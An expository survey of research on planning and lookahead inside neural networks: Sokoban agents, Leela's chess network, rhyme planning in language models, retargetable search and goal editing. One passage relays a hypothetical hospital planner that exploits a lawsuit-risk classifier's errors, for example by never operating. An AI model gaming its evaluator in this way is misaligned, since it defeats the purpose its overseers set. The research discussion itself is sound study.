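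A model can also look further ahead by running several passes before it answers. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to feed its internal activity back in as input for several steps, with each step predicting one more future token. It solved 35.5% of full-sized Sudoku puzzles. A model with ordinary training solved 12.5%, as did one given extra blank tokens, so additional computation alone did not explain the gain. The improvement on mazes was smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

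### Testing for lookahead inside a network

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for learned lookahead, as they did with the Sokoban agent and with rhyming language models. A probe may work out some of the answer itself, so researchers often compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The main one is activation patching, which replaces the activity at one place with the activity that a different input produces there. The result depends on which input is used for the replacement. Patching can also miss information spread over several places, since each place may have little effect alone.

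Causal scrubbing tests a more specific claim about what the activity represents. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a network represents only the next node on a route. If that is right, replacing its activity with activity from another problem that has the same next node should leave performance unchanged.

These methods work best when researchers already know what procedure to look for. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) chose a task simple enough to meet that condition. They trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given goal. The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

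The transformer mainly works backwards from the goal. Its first layer joins the two ends of each link, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, and each later layer can move one level up the tree. With six layers, it can climb five levels. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network doesn't have to compare routes as it climbs.

For longer paths, the transformer also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs. If one stored path leads from A to B and another from B to the goal, the transformer can join them into a path from A to the goal.

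When this still isn't enough, the transformer uses a one-step heuristic. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since any other child is a dead end unless it is the goal. More than one child can qualify, so the choice is an informed guess.

Causal scrubbing preserved nearly all of the transformer's performance on paths of up to five steps, which is strong evidence that it solves them by working backwards. Patching the stored partial paths had almost no effect on short paths but a significant effect on longer ones. The evidence is less complete for the last two layers, which also apply the one-step heuristic and behave differently on long paths. The analysis also covered only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards.

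### Lookahead in Leela's policy network

Chess is a harder case because a strong network may recognise a good move without considering what follows. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy network solves in a single pass but a weaker network fails to solve. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's own next turn.

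The network has a separate stream of activity for each square of the board. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. The average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this one connection had a large effect in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

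Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which fixed-depth lookahead requires. They also selected positions where lookahead was likely to be useful.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Both affected the network's choice, but the information became weaker with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the limit of the network's lookahead. The effects also varied widely between types of position, and some attention heads mattered more when checkmate was near. A fixed horizon therefore describes the network's behavior only roughly.

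Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that it compares the two lines. The same attention head seemed to carry information back within each line separately. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect, so it is unclear how the network uses them.

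Sandmann and colleagues found that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They read out the move it would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the lookahead seemed to be working.

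Among these failures, 57% involved giving up a piece, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. The later layers tended to favor safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, it solved 72% of a separate set of such puzzles. The tendency toward safety, which helps in ordinary games, had apparently outweighed the result of the lookahead. In 97% of these positions, the network's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

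## Planners confined to one domain

A Sudoku-solving program fills in several squares, takes some back when they lead to a contradiction, and runs longer on hard puzzles. It can't do anything else, because the rules of Sudoku and the goal of a full grid are part of its code. Training can produce a planner that is just as narrow. A domain-specific planner has three marks:

- It holds a plan of several steps.
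- It revises the plan before acting on it.
- It uses more computation on harder cases.

A long horizon does not by itself make a system a planner. Stored predictions can reflect distant rewards, but they contain no steps to revise. Lookahead that searches every option to a fixed depth does no extra computation on harder problems.

A memorised routine has several steps but no way to revise them. In the two-door maze, an agent following the well-practised routine "door A, then exit D" would go through door A even if it could see from the start that rocks blocked exit D. A planner would change the whole route before moving.

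Being able to read future actions out of a network doesn't show that it is planning, because it may be following a fixed routine. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. Better evidence comes from watching a plan change, or from changing it and seeing what the network does.

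### The Sokoban agent

The best-understood case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the original version of this agent by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in search algorithm. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer passes information between neighbouring squares. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a plan can keep developing while the agent walks around.

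Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and improve with extra thinking time. After a billion steps of training, their agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large image-processing network solved 96%, an agent designed to run forward simulations 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm 56%. The agent evidently did not need a built-in planning structure, and the wrong one may even have hurt performance.

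High scores could still come from complicated heuristics, so other researchers trained similar agents and looked inside them.

### How the agent represents a plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes needed only the activity stored for the square they were predicting, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

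In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that much of the plan is readable without probes. The network's layers store 96 numbers for each square, and each number belongs to a channel that spans the whole board. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the agent plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

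The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

### How it builds and revises a route

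The network constructs routes in roughly five operations, many of which run at the same time across the board:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets mark the first squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Extending straight ahead is stronger than turning.
3. Walls and targets produce negative activity, which stops a route from running through them.
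4. When a route hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another route can take over.
5. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Extending a route from both ends saves time. If each end grows by one square per operation, a ten-square route takes five operations instead of ten.

The competition in the fifth operation can turn a small advantage into a clear choice. As a simplified example, suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and in each round the larger number gains half the difference between them and the smaller loses the same amount. The numbers become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. In a level with two equally good routes, the real network settled on one within a few steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions,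 both routes stayed active.

The researchers also tested how the network prunes routes. In one large level, a route growing backwards from a target reached a junction and continued straight, because straight extensions are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another. Negative activity then spread back towards the junction, and the search took the other branch and found the solution. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network tried to extend the route through the wall.

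Bush and colleagues saw the agent revise its plans for more complicated reasons. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box and target. Over the next few rounds of processing, it switched to a longer route. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them couldn't reach any other target, so the agent found a new destination for the other box.

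To make these revisions, the network must predict some of the consequences of its actions. The weights that extend a route produce activity at the square a pushed box would reach, so the network has learned part of an environment model without being trained to predict the next state.

### Does it compare whole plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found that routes compete, which weakens that conclusion. But they compete square by square, and the paper found no score for the length of a plan.

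The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because its network finishes building that one first. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the agent chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activity. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. A planner that compared the routes' total lengths would have chosen the shorter one both times.

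The agent's evaluator is therefore crude, but it suits the task. The agent loses only 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for solving the level, so finding a route that works matters much more than finding the shortest one.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers edited its activity so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the first square of the long route was marked with an arrow pointing along that route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

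| Edited route | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The edits also changed the rest of the plan, so the agent was not just obeying an altered arrow on one square.

Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and edited one square at a time. They redirected a box on 82.5% of attempts, counting an attempt as successful if any alternative direction worked. The agent seemed to resist edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it, which a memorised routine would be unlikely to do.

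### Extra thinking time

The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so it can compute more before its first important move only by delaying that move. Researchers can force a delay by showing it the same board several times before letting it act. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six of these extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

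Bush and colleagues designed levels to show how the agent uses the time. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a quick reward but seals the corridor. The agent can avoid this mistake only if its backward search reaches the entrance before it pushes that box.

| Corridor length | Forced thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
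|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the probes showed the route growing backwards from the far end. When it reached the entrance, the agent changed its first move. A search that extends a few squares per step would produce this pattern.

The agent can also delay without being forced. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often walks in a circle before a push it can't undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They trained another version that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving. This version spent more of its delay time standing still, but the total length of the delays stayed the same, which suggests that the agent circles because it needs the time.

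The agent therefore has all three marks, although the levels that are hard for A* are not necessarily hard for the agent. The benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to examine.

### Altered and larger levels

A planner should handle some situations it never met in training. Bush and colleagues gave the agent levels with five or six boxes, and it still formed plans connecting boxes to targets. It even formed plans in levels where they had removed it from the board, though some of these plans later faded. When a new wall blocked a planned route after the first move, the agent found a way round. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. Bush and colleagues suggest the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

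The network had more trouble with larger levels. The part that chooses the final action works only on the 10 by 10 grids used in training, counting the outer walls, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe. The rest of the network could then solve some much larger levels, including one of 13 by 17. But it failed on zigzag corridors in grids larger than 15 by 15, and on a level with a misleading dead end when the researchers enlarged that level from 20 by 20 to 30 by 30.

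*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes these failures to a signal that weakens slightly with each extension, so on large boards a plan dies out after about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level at 40 by 40. Larger factors made the network unreliable, and its plan could get stuck in a loop. The procedure for extending a route therefore generalizes to larger boards than the signal strength does, because training had adjusted that strength only for small boards.

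The goal and the rules remain built into the network's weights. Routes start at boxes and targets and stop at walls because the weights respond to the colours that represent these objects. Editing an arrow changes the route to a target but does not give the network a new kind of goal.

Four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights developed similar channels and connections. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent layers, and preliminary evidence in a simplified version of Pacman. All of these tasks use a grid that the network can see in full, which makes it easy to store a plan as a map. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment, where it may have no such map to use.

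### Planning a rhyme

Language models are a harder case because their plans have no obvious layout. The best-known evidence comes from rhyming couplets. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey's group found that the model represented "rabbit" before writing the words that led up to it. Changing this representation changed both the final word and the words before it.

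Hanna and Ameisen tested for both effects, which they call forward and backward planning, in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

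The researchers then looked for features, patterns of internal activity that each represent one concept. Many of the models had an "accountant" feature that was active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected the models' mistakes. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature affects the article largely through intermediate features that represent the choice between "a" and "an".

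Couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those for a different one, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers removed the last word and asked the models to complete the line with the new rhyme, the models did equally well with the original and changed wording. These models plan forwards, but they do little planning backwards from the rhyme. They mostly write the second line freely and use the first line to find a rhyme when they are near the end.

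There were exceptions over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, the model represented a particular word, such as "night", early enough to set up the phrase "in the night". Larger models did this more often.

### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* used activation patching on larger models, at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The replacement activity came from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line switched to that rhyme when the researchers patched every layer.

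| Model | Switched after replacing the last word | Switched after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes also detected information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the Qwen and Llama models, but patching it there had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, the position controlling the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break around the 30th layer. Five attention heads carried most of the information, and replacing only what they carried switched the rhyme 57% of the time. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

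Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters. A model can also rhyme well by looking back at the last word, so it hasn't failed at the task if it doesn't store a rhyme at the line break.

### Do language models have the three marks?

A target word is only part of a plan. It specifies how the line will end, but not the words that lead up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to a plan of several steps, because its target also shaped those earlier words. The Qwen models also prepare for a later word when they choose "an", but only a very short distance ahead.

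There is less evidence that language models revise their plans. When researchers replaced a model's target word, the line changed, so the target influences what the model writes. But this doesn't establish that the model would drop a target by itself if it found that no sensible line could lead to it. In the Sokoban agent, an obstacle triggers the revision, and researchers can trace how the change spreads.

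The rhyme studies also don't show more computation on harder couplets. A standard transformer runs the same layers for every token, so it can't run extra layers when a rhyme is hard to find. It might still make more use of its layers when a task is difficult. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped individual layers in models working through long tasks with tools. In one coding task, skipping middle and deep layers had little effect on later predictions in the first turn but a large effect by the fourth. However, the input also grows with each turn, so the change may reflect input length as much as planning difficulty.

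Steering towards a rhyme is therefore better described as part of a planner than as a complete one. A model that writes out its reasoning could have all three marks, since it can draft a line, reject it and spend longer when the rhyme is difficult.

A planner in a language model may have a domain as narrow as the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to plan for articles and for couplets within a forward pass, and that a model can plan for one without planning for the other.

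## Retargetable search

The Sokoban agent can plan on boards it has never seen, but only to put boxes on targets. In retargetable search, the goal is an input. Researchers can test for it by giving a system a goal it wasn't trained on, without changing its weights, and checking whether it produces good plans.

Suppose an agent in the two-door maze has a table of the right moves for reaching each of the four exits. If someone asks it to collect the smallest reward above zero, the table has no entry for that goal. An agent with retargetable search can compare the rewards on the four routes, which are 0, 10, 7 and 2, and go through door B to exit F.

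Trained networks are harder to test than tables because they often respond sensibly to goals that resemble familiar ones. If a network with goal-conditioned values has learned to reach 90 of the 100 squares in a grid, it can probably reach the other ten. A stronger test uses a different kind of goal, such as visiting two squares in a particular order. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a system may search well but have a poor model of its environment, or it may carry out a good plan badly. As johnswentworth points out, general-purpose search has to handle a broad range of problems, not every problem someone could state.

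Programmers have written many retargetable searches. NicholasKees and janus give the examples of A*, whose goal is a location, and tree search, whose goal is an evaluation function. Changing the location or the function redirects the search. They add that researchers don't know what form the goal would take in a search that a neural network learned.

### Subproblems as goals

Planning breaks a problem into smaller ones, which johnswentworth gives as a reason to expect retargetable search in trained networks. A trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, may include the smaller problem of getting to Sacramento. A planner that accepts any destination can call itself to find that route, while one with Seattle built in would need a separate procedure for each stop. NicholasKees and janus conclude that even training on a single goal gives some advantage to a search that takes the goal as an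 input.

Splitting a problem also saves work. A plan with five independent decisions and ten options for each has 100,000 versions, but a planner that settles the decisions one at a time considers only 50 options. A commenter on the post objected that the planner still has to generate and test options within each subproblem, much as a computer checks a list of shops for open ones. The reply was that this takes little work when the subproblems are small, and that most of the work is in making them small.

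This argument supports only as much generality as the subproblems require. On a road trip, every subproblem is about reaching a place, so the planner only needs to accept places as goals. To develop a broader search, a network would need training tasks with different kinds of subproblems, such as planning a holiday, which involves money, dates and other people's wishes.

In another comment, Ivan Vendrov agreed that recursion favours algorithms like A*, but only in recurrent networks, since a transformer would need a separate copy of the search for each level of recursion.

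### Is one general planner more compact?

One reusable procedure can take up less space than many specialised ones. Suppose an agent moves among 100 places, each with links to four others. A table for one destination needs 100 entries, one for the best move from each place. A map needs 400 entries, one for each link, plus a search procedure to use it. The table is smaller for one destination, but tables for ten destinations need 1,000 entries and tables for all 100 need 10,000, while the map stays the same size.

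johnswentworth argues that training favours small solutions, even though it has no explicit rule for doing so. A solution that uses fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it, and training is more likely to find one of them.

Vendrov disputed this, arguing that training often includes weight decay, which favours weights with a small sum of squares, and that a network with small weights need not have a short description. He also argued that if large networks had so many free parameters, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice, he said, performance drops dramatically after a reduction by a factor of about two.

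Another commenter replied that a network's weights can vary in many ways without changing its behavior, even if none of them can be removed. For example, if only the sum of two weights matters, one can rise as the other falls, but deleting either would change the result. This weakens the evidence from shrinking models but doesn't establish that training prefers general procedures. The commenter offered only preliminary mathematics for a link between small weights and simplicity. Vendrov still said that the post had made him think A*-like algorithms were substantially more likely, mainly because of its argument about heuristics.

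### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot", a component whose contents could change while the rest of the network pursued the new goal. They rely on *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023), which argues that a fully flexible agent has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, in case it is needed for another, and cannot use shortcuts that work for only one goal. An agent that always travels to the same one of the 100 places doesn't need most of the map, and would waste time searching it before every move.

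Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from separately trained modules. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a network trained as a whole could still develop separate parts for goals and planning.

Whether a goal slot is worth having depends largely on the number of training goals. The specialised table is smaller and faster than the map when there is one goal, but with many goals the map is smaller, and the information that seemed irrelevant becomes useful. A commenter on johnswentworth's post argues that agents in the real world often face problems for which they can't have memorised a response, and that training on examples that never repeat creates similar pressure. Millidge treats full separation as one end of a trade-off, and places both people and current deep learning systems somewhere in between. A network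 could therefore accept new goals within a limited range and still rely on specialised shortcuts.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an internal goal would determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, uses a trained classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behaviour depends heavily on which plans the language model suggests. As N grows, the planner starts to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits.

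The same weakness would limit retargeting. Suppose someone replaces the classifier with one for a new goal, and only one in a million of the language model's suggestions would achieve that goal. A thousand suggestions would then include a suitable one about 0.1% of the time. The planner that johnswentworth describes would partly avoid this problem because it uses the goal to choose subgoals, so a new goal changes which plans it considers. Belrose and Pope accept that a real internal search would be more sophisticated than their example, but expect it to have the same basic problem if it selects options by an internal score.

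### Heuristics for new goals

Any efficient planner needs heuristics to avoid considering hopeless plans. If it needed a different set for each goal, its ability to accept new goals would be of little use. According to johnswentworth, heuristics usually depend on the environment more than on the goal, because many goals share the same constraints. Someone with little free time should choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema. NicholasKees and janus note that most long-distance trips involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, wherever the traveller is going. A planner can also store its solutions to such common subproblems.

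This is true only within limits. Straight-line distance helps with reaching many destinations but, as johnswentworth acknowledges, not with moderating an online debate. Even within one environment, some heuristics are tied to a goal. Protecting the queen helps a chess player who wants to win, but not one who is trying to lose every piece. A learned evaluator trained on ordinary games would be just as misleading for the second player.

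When no stored heuristic fits, a planner can make one by relaxing the problem. It ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide. In a maze, it might ignore the walls. An exit three squares east and four squares north is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 squares away in a straight line, and the search can first try the squares with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit. Removing constraints never makes the best solution longer, so this estimate is never too high, which A* requires to guarantee the shortest route.

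One commenter objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because the planner has to know how to divide the problem into constraints and which of them to drop. A busy person who ignored their calendar when planning a shopping trip could spend a long time comparing shops they had no time to visit. Planning programs that use operators like Shakey's can relax problems automatically, for instance by ignoring the statements that each action makes false. But a person has already written those problems in a form that lists every constraint. A network would have to learn both such a representation and how to relax it.

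### What general agents must know

An agent that plans for many goals needs some knowledge of what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of goals, an outsider can reconstruct a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and let P̂ be the reconstructed probability. Then

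|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.22 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals therefore has to reflect the environment more accurately, even if it often fails.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent can press a left button and then try to have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then try to have it open more than k times. The best choice is the right button for k up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards. An observer can vary k and infer from the agent's button presses alone that the door opens about 70% of the time. The same method works for every other transition.

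Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstructed models were still accurate on average. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought that intelligent behaviour could do without explicit models. His wandering robots had only a few built-in behaviours, so they are not counterexamples. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

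Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could reconstruct the environment from the table, even though an agent using it would only look up actions, without predicting anything.

Such a table would soon become impractical. With ten possible subgoals, there are 1,000 sequences of three, and more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose a set of those sequences as alternatives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to reconstruct the model, which leaves about 500,000 pairs in this example. The paper also extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the full state.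 A network that handled most of these goals would have to compute its answers from something much smaller than a table. It could do this by searching or by combining stored predictions.

Handling a new environment takes more knowledge than handling a new goal. Suppose a warning light always comes on together with an engine fault. An agent can pursue goals involving both without knowing which one causes the other. But if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know that the fault can still occur. An agent could therefore pass the retargeting test in its usual environment but still plan badly after such a change.

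### Moving a goal inside a network

If a network contained a search with a replaceable goal, developers could in principle align it by writing in the goal they wanted. This is one reason johnswentworth is interested in retargetable search. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried something similar on a small scale in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

Their network has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The network was more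 likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after allowing for path length.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one middle layer, that track the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. At the point where the routes split, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

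They then raised one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of the channels, at the position where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of each step along the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse that took each step of a ten-step path with probability 0.647 would follow the whole path about 1% of the time, compared with about 3% at 0.695.

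The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. The edits may have changed the network's information about where the cheese was rather than its goal of reaching it. Either way, they only redirected the mouse to other places and did not give it a new kind of goal, such as avoiding the cheese or visiting two squares in order.

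*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks, the agent could go straight to any of them, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer of its network made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate after these changes.

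This network marks the regions the agent still has to visit with strong negative activity, not with a separate channel for each target. The activity fades as the agent collects each item, so adding a constant makes it resemble a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. When the researchers set the activity to zero in three of the maze's four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The researchers caution that the added constant may not work through the network's usual way of choosing a target, and it was hard to predict which constant would lead to which target. The experiment switched the agent only between targets it had trained on, and did not reveal a way to give it new ones.

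### Language models and written reasoning

Language models accept goals in ordinary words, so researchers can test them on a much wider range of goals. Formal planning problems are especially useful because each one lists the objects, the rules for every action, the starting state and the goal, and a program can check whether a plan works.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarises early studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which written reasoning improved planning only slightly and models struggled to correct their own mistakes. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that newer models planned much better. It tested them on problems from a 2023 planning competition, both with the standard wording and with the names obscured so that familiar words gave no clues. GPT-5 solved 205 of the standard problems and 152 of the obscured ones. Some of the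 models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote much longer reasoning for the obscured problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and its success rate fell only modestly. The rhyme experiments did not show this kind of extra computation on harder cases.

The results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, in which models succeed only at tasks similar to those in their training data. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were obscured, so familiar wording helped but was often unnecessary. However, the underlying problems stayed the same, and the Gemini models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised four of the domains despite the changed names. Earlier exposure may have helped them there. The problems also state the rules of the environment, so they test whether a model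 can plan with rules it is given, not whether it has learned how an environment works. A stricter test would combine unfamiliar rules with an unfamiliar kind of goal.

Whether a language model that reasons in writing is doing internal search depends on what one counts as the system. The network generates the steps, evaluates them and determines when to backtrack, and it can do this for many different goals with the same weights. The surrounding code mostly just adds each new token to the text, whereas the code in a chess engine runs the search. That is a good reason to treat the search as internal to the model, with the text as its working memory.

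The case against is that each forward pass may be a fairly simple reaction to the text so far, with the search existing only in the sequence, as it did with Blockhead's markers. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, its author compares written reasoning to a line of copies of one person. Each copy hears everything said so far, thinks briefly, then repeats it all and adds one word. The author suspects that this makes general-purpose search awkward, because such search needs long chains of computation on a model of the world. Commenters replied that people also search with a limited short-term memory, and that later passes can use results from earlier passes beyond the words they produced.

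NicholasKees and janus count finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates as N bits of optimisation. If each token a model writes contributes ten bits, 100 tokens could in principle pick out one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The lookup-table proposal's author doubts that the bits simply add up, because they would do so only if each token ruled out a large share of the remaining options. A model that tries 100 complete strategies and learns nothing from its failures selects one option in 100, which is less than seven bits. The amount of text a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how well it searches.

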